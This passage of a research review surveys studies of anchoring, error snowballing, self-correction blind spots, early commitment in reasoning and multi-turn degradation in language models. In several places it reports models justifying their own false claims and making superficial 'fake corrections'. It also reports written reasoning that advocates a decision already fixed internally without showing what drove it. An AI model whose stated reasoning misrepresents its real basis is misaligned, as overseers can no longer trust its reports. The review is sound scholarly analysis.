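Huang and colleagues asked eleven models 60 questions in the same two steps. For example, a model first said whether the number of fjords in Norway is higher or lower than 2500, then estimated the number. They ran each question 100 times with each anchor. The average anchoring index ranged from 0.28 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to 0.62 for a Llama model with one billion parameters, and GPT-4o scored 0.34. Six of the eleven models anchored at least as much as people do, so the paper's conclusion that most models do rests on a narrow majority. The three most capable models all fell below the human range. The averages are somewhat too high because Huang and colleagues took the absolute value of each index, which counted estimates that moved away from the anchor as anchoring.

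In a second test, an unrelated sentence such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" came before a question such as the weight of a pelican. Here a question counted as anchored if the answers changed by more than 20% on average and the change was statistically significant. The small Llama model was anchored on 68% of the questions, GPT-4o on 13%, and Qwen3-235B in its reasoning mode on 5%. Most of the models were more easily anchored by a number they had just compared to the answer than by an unrelated one.

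In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) measured anchoring from models' answer probabilities instead of their written answers. For each prompt, he averaged all the answers from 0% to 100%, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. He tested six small open models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B, and left the question about African countries out of the totals because the models may have seen it in training. Raising the anchor from 10 to 65 typically raised the average answer by 7.17 percentage points, an index of about 0.13. The shift in the original experiment with people was 20 points. Most shifts went in the expected direction, though Llama-2-7B sometimes moved the other way. The comparison with people is rough because the human figure comes from one question and the models answered five different ones. All six models are also far behind current systems.

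He also tried to measure how much the anchor contributed. The prompt had four parts: the scene, the comparison, the question and the anchor. The other three parts can be present or absent in eight combinations, and for each one he calculated how much adding the anchor changed the log-probability of an answer. The average of the eight changes is the anchor's Banzhaf value, a measure from the study of voting power. He then averaged this value over all 101 possible answers and compared the high anchor with the low one.

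The two measures often disagreed. GPT-Neo's estimates usually moved toward the anchor while its attribution score moved the opposite way. On a combined ranking, Phi-2 came second despite small shifts in its estimates, and Falcon came fifth despite large ones. The averaging probably explains much of the disagreement. If the number 65 makes answers near 65 more likely, and the number 10 does the same for answers near 10, the model is strongly anchored. But the average over all 101 answers could be the same in both cases, and the attribution measure would then not detect the anchoring. So the shifts in the estimates are the better evidence of anchoring in this study.

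### When the number is a reasonable hint

Numbers in real prompts often carry information, unlike a number from a wheel of fortune. If someone asks whether Norway has more or fewer than 2500 fjords, the true figure is probably not 12, so a model that moves its estimate toward 2500 may be drawing a sensible inference from the question.

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) shows that anchoring depends heavily on what other information the model has. He tested gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on general-knowledge questions and on questions about invented quantities. The median anchoring index was exactly 0 for the general-knowledge questions and between 0.90 and 1.01 for the invented quantities. Telling the model that the study was about anchoring did not reduce the effect. Bose points out that repeating the anchor may be rational for an invented quantity, because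 the model has no other information. People differ from the model mainly on questions they partly know, where they still give the anchor some weight. Bose did not test questions that the model partly knows, where a real bias would be easiest to recognise.

Keeping the number the same and changing only its stated source separates the effect of a useful hint from that of an irrelevant number more clearly. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) described the same anchors either as the output of an unrelated random-number generator or as coming from a reliable reference. The anchors were 1.5 times the true value and the true value divided by 1.5, so a true value of 300 gave anchors of 450 and 200. Jhang calculated the index from logarithms so that overestimates and underestimates by the same factor count equally. A model that answered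 330 after the high anchor and 270 after the low one would score ln(330/270) / ln(450/200), or about 0.25.

With the random numbers, the index was small for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and only 0.04 for gpt-oss-120B, but about 0.95 for Qwen3-8B, which answered without written reasoning. The prompt described the number as random, so reasonable inference cannot explain the Qwen3-8B result. The low scores are harder to interpret, because a model that can already produce the answer does not need an anchor. GPT-6.1 Sol answered so many of the questions correctly in a trial run that Jhang excluded its anchoring results from his formal tests. Asking the strongest models about invented quantities, after giving them an explicitly random number, would be a more revealing test.

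Confidence may also matter more than knowledge in resisting anchors. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) cites an earlier paper by Owusu and Feldman, which found that models can resist anchors when they are confidently wrong, while models with low confidence remain susceptible even when they are accurate. This is roughly what one would expect from the way models choose words. If an anchor multiplies the odds of an answer by 2.7, an uncertain model that gave that answer a probability of 50% would now give it 73%, but a model confident in a different answer, rightly or wrongly, might go only from 1% to 2.7%.

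### Where the effect travels inside a model

In activation patching, researchers run a model on two versions of a prompt, copy some internal values from one run into the other, and measure how much the answer changes. Huang and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten questions that had already shown anchoring. The model processes text through 32 layers in sequence. The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" affected the answer only through the layers before the middle, so the paper describes anchoring as shallow. The model's own first reply, "Higher" or "Lower", had almost no effect. At least in this small sample, the estimate moved because of the number in the question, not to keep it consistent with the model's earlier reply.

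However, "shallow" may be a misleading description. The experiment patched the values at the anchor's position in the text. By the middle layers, information about the number may already have moved to later positions, where it can still influence the answer even if patching the anchor's own position no longer has an effect.

Owusu and colleagues traced the connections between components instead. They gave 100 estimation questions nine answer options each and put a sentence about a slot machine, which included a number, before each question. In the control version, a string of Xs replaced the number. They measured the model's raw score for the correct option minus its score for the option that matched the anchor. Anchors lowered this difference in all four models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

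The researchers then ranked the connections by their estimated contribution. To test the ranking, they kept the top-ranked connections as they were in the control run and replaced everything else with values from the anchored run. If the selected connections carry the effect, the model should behave almost as if it had never seen the anchor. On a scale where 1 is the best possible result, the best method for ranking connections scored 0.92 to 0.97, while the corresponding method for ranking whole components scored 0.60 to 0.71. Specific connections therefore seem to account for the effect better than any small set of "biased" components does.

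Low and high anchors used largely the same routes. About two thirds of the top 5% of connections were the same for both, and the set found with one kind of anchor worked almost as well for the other. In Llama, these routes lay mostly in the earlier layers, in line with Huang and colleagues, who had used one of the same Llama models. In Qwen, they lay in the middle and later layers, so anchoring is not generally an early-layer effect. All the anchors were irrelevant, so it remains open whether these routes carry only misleading numbers or any number in the prompt. If they carry any number, blocking them would also make a model worse at using good information.

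### Earlier scores and model graders

Many companies use language models to grade text, including text that another model has written and revised several times. The score from one round often remains in the context of the next. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested how such a score affects the new grade. Eight models graded 20 fixed texts on a scale from 0 to 5, where 4 or more counted as acceptable. In one condition, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the grading criteria. In another, it also said that the text was a revision and gave the attempt number and a prior score. This score was a random number below 4, unrelated to the text's quality, but the prompt did not say so. The table, based on 185,271 valid grades, shows how much the added information changed the grades.

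| Grader | Change in average score | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | +4.2 |

The change in score is statistically significant for every model except Llama-3.1-8B. Size and general ability did not reduce the effect, since the scores of the two best-known commercial models changed most.

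It is less clear that the number itself caused the shift. If it did, a prior score of 1.0 should lower the grade more than a prior score of 3.9. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1 gave an average grade of 5.00 with no extra information, 4.80 when told only that the text was a revision, and 4.36 when also given an attempt number and a prior score. Whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9 made hardly any difference. This looks more like a response to the information that an earlier version had failed than like anchoring in the strict sense. On a summarisation task the number did matter, and each additional point in the prior score raised GPT-4.1's grade by about 0.27. Telling the model to disregard the earlier score eliminated this dependence but did not reduce the average drop, which was 0.46 points with the instruction and 0.43 without it. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased the drop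 to 0.63. Reasoning models did comparatively well in the tests by Huang and colleagues, so written reasoning evidently does not help with every kind of anchor.

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested categories instead of scores. They used 441 samples from a system that checks whether messaging campaigns comply with the rules, each labelled by a human reviewer. An older classifier had labelled 222 of them wrongly. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these without the old label in its context and 11.3% with it, a 48% drop. For the other 219, the experimenters supplied a randomly chosen wrong label. GPT-4.1 had classified 167 of these correctly without a label, and it switched to the wrong label on 17 of them (10.18%). In this task, the instruction to ignore earlier judgments did prevent the drop in accuracy.

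These results show that an earlier verdict influences a later one, but not that seeing earlier verdicts makes graders worse overall, because every label the model saw was wrong. In practice the older classifier was right about half the time, and GPT-4.1 without any label did no better, at 215 correct out of 441. Correct labels would presumably have pulled its judgments toward the right answer. The stronger reason to keep old verdicts out of the context is that a second opinion is much less useful if it partly copies the first.

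### Anchoring and belief perseverance

Anchoring somewhat resembles the firefighter experiment. According to one explanation of anchoring in people, the selective accessibility model, someone who considers whether the answer might be 65 thinks of facts that fit 65, and these facts then shape the estimate. The facts could persist after the number is withdrawn, much as the students' explanations persisted after the case histories were discredited.

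Anchoring experiments do not test belief perseverance, because the anchor is never withdrawn. Jhang's prompts described a number as random from the start, which tests whether a model can ignore worthless information, not whether it can give up a conclusion. Huang and colleagues gave two models an extra turn to refine their answers, but this did not test perseverance either, because the extra turn did not tell the models that anything was wrong with the anchor. After that turn, the index fell slightly for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.39 to 0.37, and rose for Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.46 to 0.56. Some experiments come closer by changing the facts of a logic problem after the model has answered, or by presenting a wrong answer as the model's own earlier reply.

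A shift toward an anchor may even indicate that an estimate is easy to change. A model with an index of 0.95 has almost no independent estimate and might follow the next number just as readily. If a model resists anchors because it is confident, it might resist a valid correction for the same reason. Anchoring and perseverance could therefore be most common in different models.

To test whether a model stops relying on a number after it is discredited, an experimenter could present the number as reliable, ask for an estimate, reveal that the number was random, and ask again. Suppose a model estimates 40 when it has seen no number and 60 after reading that a reliable source gives 65. The move to 60 is reasonable because the model has been told the source is reliable. If the model returns to 40 after the retraction, it has stopped using the number. If it stays at 60, it has kept the estimate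 even though the reason for it is gone.

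## Commitment to a first answer within a single response

When asked "Is 9677 a prime number?" in 2023, GPT-4 started its reply with "no", before any working, and then claimed that 13 × 745 = 9677. The product is 9685, and 9677 is prime. In a separate conversation, GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 does not divide 9677. GPT-4 produced the initial wrong "no" itself, whereas an anchor in a prompt is supplied to the model.

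### False claims that support an earlier one

The example comes from *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023). A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, and it snowballs when the model adds further false statements to justify it. The researchers wrote 500 yes-or-no questions of each of three kinds: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a list of one-way flights allows a trip between two cities. In more than 95% of their answers, ChatGPT and GPT-4 began with "yes" or "no". ChatGPT averaged 40% correct and GPT-4 averaged 17%.

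When the models gave a wrong answer, they always went on to justify it. Zhang and colleagues took the false claim out of each justification and asked the same model about it in a new session. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. The researchers attribute this to the limited amount of computation a model does for each word. These problems need many steps in sequence, so the first word is often a guess, and the rest of the response depends on it.

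The right response to a false claim was "no", so a model that leans toward "no" would also have scored well in the second stage. Such a bias could explain both stages of the prime-number test, where the wrong first answer was also "no", but not the results of the other two tests, where the wrong first answer was "yes".

When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the models answered all the senator questions correctly and made errors on at most 10% of the prime number questions and 30% of the flight problems. About 95% of the remaining failures contained snowballed claims, because a false reasoning step can lead to more errors in later steps, just as a false first word can. Errors can also carry over into later turns of a conversation in this way.

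Both models are now of historical interest, and it isn't clear whether better ones still have the problem. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked long factual answers claim by claim and measured how many times as likely a claim was to be unsupported right after an unsupported claim as right after a supported one. In Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, this ratio rose with size, from 1.08 to 1.71. Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models are less reliable.

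The probabilities behind the ratio don't support so broad a conclusion, because the largest model did better than the smallest after both sound and unsupported claims. After a sound claim, the rate of unsupported claims fell from 74% in the smallest model to 29% in the largest. Multiplying these rates by the ratios gives the rate after an unsupported claim, which fell from about 80% to about 50%. The smallest model's ratio also couldn't exceed 1.35, since a rate of 74% can't rise above 100%. Still, the gap between the two rates widened from about 6 percentage points to 21, so errors do seem to cluster more in larger models, even though these models make fewer errors.

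Errors may cluster because a model has little knowledge of that part of the topic, so clustering does not prove that one error causes the next. Chakrabarti removed some of this problem by limiting the comparison to answers with both sound and unsupported claims. An intervention provides stronger evidence. Chakrabarti used a stronger model to adjust the original model's word probabilities between an unsupported claim and the next claim, while holding the average disagreement between the two models constant. This prevented 21–60% of the second errors. Some of the stronger model's knowledge may have carried over, but the result suggests that what a model writes just after an error affects whether it makes another.

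### The same error in a model's reply or a user's message

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models overlook errors because the errors are in their own replies. In one version of the simplest problem, the user asked for 1 + 1 and the experimenter began the model's reply with "The answer is 3". One model ended the reply there without comment. When the same sentence was in the user's message instead, that model politely corrected the user.

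Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − P(correct | error in the model's reply) / P(correct | error in the user's message)

Each probability is the share of problems on which the model reaches the right answer. A model that recovers from 80% of the errors in the user's message and 20% of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 75%. A blind spot of 0% means the model recovers equally often in both cases.

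The benchmark contains 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems with planted reasoning errors, and 448 problems with errors that language models had actually made. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without long reasoning, and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The models could evidently correct many of these errors, because they did so when the errors appeared in the user's message.

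Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the open models' blind spot by 89.3% on average. The table shows how often models reached the right answer despite an error in their own reply, averaged over the three sets of problems. The last column shows results without the added word for a related reasoning model, or for the same model in its reasoning mode.

| Model | No added word | With "Wait" | Reasoning counterpart |
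|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32.8% | 85.6% | 87.6% |

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In several common datasets for training chat models, the median example contains no words such as "wait", "but" or "however", which often introduce a correction. In two datasets of text written by reasoning models, the median example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 of these reasoning texts cut its blind spot by 76% on average, and from 97% to 35% on school mathematics problems. Reasoning models had blind spots near zero or slightly negative, so the blind spot mainly affects models that answer directly.

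The model has to write a new reply when the error is in the user's message, but when the error is in its own reply, it has just finished a sentence that looks like a complete answer, and the most likely next step is to stop. It would therefore be a mistake to read this result as reluctance to admit one's own errors. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of who wrote the error from the effect of where it appears in the conversation. The success of "Wait" fits the position explanation well, since the word makes stopping there unlikely. However, the benchmark contains only wrong answers, so these scores do not measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right one.

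### Whether planted errors represent natural ones

If a model leaves its own mistake in place, it may lack the knowledge to correct it. A planted error avoids this ambiguity, because a model that corrects "1 + 1 = 3" for a user clearly has the necessary knowledge. But a model would almost never write "1 + 1 = 3" by itself, and it may behave differently after such a strange error than after a plausible one. Tsui therefore says that the 64.5% is a property of the controlled design and not an estimate of how often models fail to correct themselves in use.

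Tsui also moved mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected into the user's message. The models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. The blind-spot formula is useless here because the models' score on these errors in their own replies is zero by definition. The test does give a lower bound on the share of these errors that the models were able to catch. The errors they missed could reflect missing knowledge, commitment or both.

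The mistakes in the study by Zhang and colleagues were also natural, yet the models rejected 67% and 87% of them. This is probably because Zhang and colleagues chose questions whose false justifications are easy to check, then asked directly about one isolated claim. The models in Tsui's test had to notice the mistake without being asked about it directly and still reach the right answer. The share of errors a model identifies therefore depends heavily on how much help it gets in finding them, which also matters for any review in a separate session.

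### Confirming and correcting reflections

Reasoning models often write "Wait" unprompted and then check their work. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often this changes the answer, using 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. Another model marked every point where a solution reached a possible final answer, and human checkers agreed with 94% of a sample of these marks. The text between one such answer and the next counts as a reflection.

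A reflection is confirming if the model keeps its answer, right or wrong, and correcting if the model changes a wrong answer to a right one. The model can also switch from one wrong answer to another or from a right answer to a wrong one. More than 90% of reflections were confirming, and for most models under 2% were correcting. Everything after the first answer made up 17–48% of the text and raised accuracy by only 1.4–3.5 percentage points.

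These figures do not show that the models were stubborn, because most confirmations of a right answer are exactly what one would want. Final accuracy depends on three quantities:

final accuracy = a × k + (1 − a) × r

Here a is the share of first answers that are right, k is the probability that the model keeps a right first answer, and r is the probability that it repairs a wrong one. Suppose a is 0.70, k is 0.99 and r is 0.10. Final accuracy is then 0.693 + 0.030, or about 72%, a gain of roughly 2 points, which is typical of what Kang and colleagues found. The model repairs a wrong answer in only 3 of every 100 runs. If each run has two or more reflections, those that correct a wrong answer make up at most 1.5% of all reflections. The percentage would be just as low if the model got 97% of its first answers right and repaired all the others, so only r measures rigidity.

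*FoE* (Forest of Errors; Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the figures needed to estimate r. It compares the first full solution in a model's reasoning with the later ones, leaving out cases where both were right. For Qwen3-32B on problems from the 2025 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, 79.9% of the remaining cases stayed wrong, 7.1% went from wrong to right and 13.0% went from right to wrong. The repair rate should count only cases that started out wrong, so it is 7.1 / (79.9 + 7.1), or about 8%, and the other 92% of wrong first solutions stayed wrong. The same calculation for all ten combinations of model and dataset gives repair rates between 1% and 8%. The paper treats figures like 79.9% as the probability that a wrong first solution stays wrong, but those percentages are also based on cases that started out right.

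In every combination, more cases went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Kang and colleagues measured small gains, partly with the same models, but they looked at the final answer, and a model can write a wrong second solution and still submit its first. Both studies found that models rarely correct a wrong first solution.

A low repair rate can also mean that the problem is too hard. Comparing new attempts with continued reasoning on problems a model first got wrong would separate the two explanations. Only a higher success rate for new attempts would point to commitment.

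Kang and colleagues also found that reflections are useful in training. They trained two small models on solutions that stopped at the first candidate answer or continued to the sixth, keeping the total amount of text the same. Models trained on the longer solutions were about 4 percentage points more accurate. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that gain, and later reflections for 0.3 points.

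### Errors that a model has been told about

If a model is told about its mistake and still fails to repair it, the failure can't be explained by the model not detecting the mistake. Jiang and colleagues inserted prompts into Qwen3-8B's reasoning that signalled an error near the beginning. During the first solution, the model corrected the error in 67.1% of cases. In 32.4%, it edited the text superficially but continued with the same faulty logic, which the study calls a fake correction. In later solutions, 64.2% of responses were fake corrections and 31.1% were refusals, leaving about 5% for true corrections.

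This is perhaps the clearest evidence of commitment within a single response, because the model had the relevant information and still carried on. However, by the later solutions the error was further back in the text and more reasoning had built on it, so the model may have carried on partly because of that distance and not only because of its earlier conclusion. Jiang and colleagues also arranged errors into trees showing which error seemed to have caused which. Correcting the original error slowed the growth of new ones, even after several had followed. Correcting a late error did little, because the original continued to produce others.

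Evidence from outside mathematics is less encouraging about reflection. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to write new trick questions for a psychological test, each with a tempting wrong answer. Other models graded the questions, and the original model then explained each failure and tried again. After the second attempt, 44% of the questions were valid, up from 23%.

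Luck could account for most of that improvement. If every failed question got a second attempt with the original 23% chance of success, the total would reach 0.23 + 0.77 × 0.23, or about 41%. Of the 567 retries that failed, 85% failed for the same kind of reason as before, such as copying a known question. The models repeated the same kind of mistake in new questions, which looks more like a mental set than holding on to a particular answer.

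### First guesses and hidden decisions

The simplest theory of commitment says that a model picks an answer before it reasons and then argues for it. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* expresses this as a formula. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) assumes that a model first draws a hypothesis h₀ from the possibilities suggested by the question, and then writes each word with the probability

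P(word t | question, h₀, words 1 to t − 1)

Words that contradict the model's first hypothesis, h₀, have a low probability, so the reasoning that follows tends to support h₀. This "hypothesis lock-in" is an idealisation, and experiments are needed to measure how strongly h₀ constrains a real model.

*The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimated reasoning models' first guesses by making them answer immediately, 64 times per question. On the 2024 AIME, DeepSeek-R1's most common immediate answer was right for 3.3% of the problems, while its answers after reasoning were right for 76.7%, which would be impossible if the model always kept its first guess.

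The guesses still affected the length of the reasoning, which was 21–43% longer when a model's immediate answers were far from its eventual answer than when they were close. Differences in difficulty probably don't explain this, because the models took about equally long to reach their first written answer. Dang and colleagues then deleted the question from the context as soon as a smaller model had written an answer. This cut the remaining reasoning by 31–53% and hardly changed accuracy. They conclude that the question keeps bringing back the first guess, which leads the model to recheck a result it has already worked out. The problem here is excessive checking, not a failure to correct mistakes.

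Decisions about actions may form earlier than answers to mathematics problems. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal values whether the model would use an external tool. In some cases the classifier could predict this before the model had written any reasoning. Shifting those internal values changed the decision in 7–79% of cases, depending on the model and test, and the written reasoning often justified the new decision. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) calls this kind of reasoning "advocacy", which may mention the decisive fact without affecting the answer.

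In longer mathematical and logical reasoning, commitment usually comes later. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence and made it answer. The final answer typically became stable after one decisive sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. One Gemma model reached it after 13–23% of its reasoning and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. Before the boundary, models sometimes revised answers they had given with considerable confidence. After it, they often wrote as if they were rechecking the answer, but its probability barely changed.

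Scalena and colleagues kept only runs in which reasoning raised the probability of the correct answer by at least 0.5. The stable answers in these runs were therefore nearly all correct, and the later reasoning was redundant but harmless. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) gives a comparable figure for wrong answers. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that reads images, answered multiple-choice questions incorrectly, it had settled on the wrong option by the midpoint of its reasoning in 33.8% of cases. Early commitment cannot fully explain the other two thirds, because the model had not yet settled on the wrong option halfway through.

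### Opening words that select a style

A model can also commit to a way of reasoning before it commits to an answer. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, changed only the first word of the reasoning in small models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3. Starting with "Okay" or "Alright" led to long reasoning with frequent rechecking and better results in mathematics, while starting with "To" led to a short, direct solution.

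The models often used the wrong style for the task. When asked for 6 + 3 in base 7 (where the answer is 12), they usually answered directly, and starting the response with "Okay" improved accuracy on such problems by up to 60%. For questions about capital cities, they tended to reason at length, although a direct answer was more often right. The training data probably contributed, since it included both styles with little indication of when each is suitable.

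This resembles a mental set in that one early choice determines the method for everything that follows. But Luchins's students needed at least one practice problem to pick up the long formula, while the model already has the habit from training and the first word only selects it. Changing that word is also an easy way to recover other methods. In a related experiment, Nguyen and colleagues started repeated attempts with different likely opening words, and late in training this raised the chance that at least one succeeded.

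### The Martingale Score

Many questions have no answer that an experimenter can check, so nobody can count how many right answers a model keeps or how many wrong ones it repairs. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, proposed a measure that needs only the model's confidence at different points. It relies on a property of ideal reasoners who update by Bayes' rule. Someone who now gives an event a probability of 0.7, but expects to give it 0.8 after thinking further, should already say 0.8. The later probability may turn out higher or lower, but on average it should equal the present one:

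E[later belief | starting belief = p] = p

A sequence with this property is called a martingale. To test for it, He and colleagues fit a straight line to many questions:

later belief − starting belief = M × starting belief + c + error

M is the Martingale Score, which is zero for an ideal reasoner. Suppose beliefs that start at 0.7 rise by 0.1 on average and beliefs that start at 0.3 fall by 0.1. The slope is (0.1 − (−0.1)) / (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.2 / 0.4, or 0.5. A positive score means beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already lean, which He and colleagues call entrenchment, while a negative score means they tend to move back.

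The study tested six models on forecasts of real events, disputed opinions from the online forum ChangeMyView, and decisions about whether to accept scientific papers. Each model reasoned step by step in one condition and debated a copy of itself in the other. The table shows the scores when the models received no special instructions.

| Model | Forecasts, reasoning | Opinions, reasoning | Papers, reasoning | Forecasts, debate | Opinions, debate | Papers, debate |
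|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.067 | 0.073 | −0.044 | 0.094 | 0.189 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.021 | 0.050 | 0.068 | 0.056 | 0.085 | 0.037 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.034 | 0.116 | 0.103 | −0.093 | 0.074 | 0.134 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.101 | −0.020 | 0.097 | 0.088 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035 | 0.142 | 0.089 | 0.008 | 0.090 | 0.117 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018 | 0.104 | 0.082 | 0.010 | 0.110 | 0.175 |

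These scores are per reasoning step, so a small bias can add up over a long text. Including two further conditions with special instructions, 51 of the 54 scores for step-by-step reasoning were positive. Telling models to question their own opinion made little difference on average (0.072, compared with 0.075 without instructions). He and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 was the least entrenched model and that debate reduced entrenchment. That reduction appeared mainly in the forecasts, since most of the scores for papers were higher with debate.

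An underconfident starting estimate can also produce a positive slope, so a positive score does not necessarily indicate stubbornness. Suppose a model's knowledge supports probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 for two events. If it starts at 0.7 and 0.3 and then reasons its way to the better-supported figures, the updates are again +0.1 and −0.1, and M is again 0.5.

Comparing forecasts with outcomes can distinguish the two explanations. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so lower is better. For events first forecast at 0.7, moving to 0.8 improves the expected Brier score from 0.17 to 0.16 if they happen 80% of the time, but worsens it from 0.21 to 0.22 if they happen 70% of the time.

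The evidence from He and colleagues is mixed on this point. In forecasting, combinations of model and instructions with scores further from zero had worse Brier scores, which suggests that entrenchment does harm. But individual updates moved slightly closer to the truth on average, as we would expect if the starting estimates were underconfident. Both explanations may be partly right. The confidence ratings are also indirect, because they come from GPT-4o, which was instructed to give its own assessment after reading each step. A positive score may therefore partly reflect the persuasive effect of one-sided reasoning on GPT-4o.

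Errors in these ratings can distort the slope in the other direction. Suppose a model's confidence stays at 0.5 throughout, but the first rating is 0.6 for one question and 0.4 for another, and both later ratings are 0.5. The apparent updates are −0.1 and +0.1, which gives a slope of −1 although the model's confidence never changed. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, corrected for this bias in a study of five frontier models that chose simulated laboratory experiments and saw the results. The corrected scores were still negative, so the models' beliefs moved too far in response to new data.

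The two studies are compatible, because He and colleagues mostly measured the effect of a model adding more of its own reasoning, while Akke and colleagues gave models new results at every step. A model could well become more confident as it reasons further and still overreact to new evidence. In the laboratory task, the models also kept proposing experiments close to those already in their context, even though exploration came up in their reasoning 92% of the time. Removing the history of earlier experiments restored exploration.

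## Early assumptions when a task is revealed over several turns

Most of the experiments on single responses gave the model the whole question before it wrote anything. Real users often state only part of a request and add the rest in later messages. A model that answers the first message has to guess the missing details, and its guesses stay in the context for the rest of the conversation. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much worse models do when a request arrives in parts, and several later studies build on its method.

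### One problem asked in three ways

In one of their problems, a boy called Jay is preparing for a snowball fight with his sister. He can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. The question is how long he needs to have 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours.

In the full condition, the model gets the original problem in one message. For the sharded condition, Laban and colleagues split the problem into five pieces, or shards. The first is the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready. The other four are the facts that he is preparing for a fight with his sister, that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. The user reveals at most one shard per turn. In the concatenated condition, the model gets all five shards in one message, as a bulleted list.

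If the shards arrive in this order, the first message contains none of the numbers. After the fourth, 3 hours is a reasonable answer, since 60 / 20 = 3. The fifth shard makes that answer wrong, so the model has to redo the calculation.

The concatenated prompt gives the model nearly the same wording as the sharded conversation but without the model's earlier replies, so comparing the two conditions shows how the model does with a fresh start. The gap between the full and concatenated conditions measures how much the rewording alone lowers performance.

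GPT-4o-mini played the user. It had all the shards and revealed the one that fitted best at each point, for example to answer a question from the tested model. The tested model was not told that more details would follow. Each conversation ended when the model answered correctly or the shards ran out, and the model was scored on its best answer. This scoring favours the sharded condition, since the other two allow only one attempt. It also means that the losses cannot come from models that answered correctly and then changed their answer.

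The six tasks were writing Python functions, writing database queries, issuing commands to software tools, solving school mathematics problems, captioning tables and summarising about twenty documents with citations. Laban and colleagues prepared 90 to 120 instructions for each task and ran each one ten times per condition with 15 models, which produced more than 200,000 conversations. They checked a sample by hand and found that errors by the simulated user or in the automatic grading had disadvantaged the model in fewer than 2% of conversations.

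### How much the models lost

Every model did worse on every task in the sharded condition than in the full one. The table gives scores from 0 to 100, averaged over the models.

| Task | Full | Concatenated | Sharded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 72 | 66 | 51 |
| Database queries | 88 | 81 | 36 |
| Tool commands | 90 | 89 | 51 |
| School mathematics | 87 | 86 | 60 |
| Table captions | 36 | 36 | 24 |
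| Summaries | 22 | 21 | 14 |

Laban and colleagues report that performance fell by an average of 39% from full to sharded instructions, while performance on concatenated instructions was 95.1% of full performance. Rewording therefore explains little of the loss. The 95.1% is partly a result of selection, because they discarded any instruction whose concatenated version scored below 80% of the original in trial runs. This selection makes the concatenated condition a better control, but it also makes the figure weak evidence of how models cope with reworded requests in general.

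The paper's introduction also describes the loss as a fall from 90 to 65 points, which is a 28% loss and differs from the 39% because the two figures are calculated differently. For the 39%, the researchers worked out the percentage lost by each model on each task and then averaged the percentages, so a task with low scores counts as much as one with high scores. For instance, GPT-4.1's score on summaries fell by only 13 points, from 26.5 to 13.3, but that is a 50% loss. The detailed results show a drop similar to the introduction's 25 points, but at lower levels, with the average over all models and tasks falling from about 66 to about 39 points. A starting score of 90 is typical only of stronger models on tasks with right-or-wrong answers.

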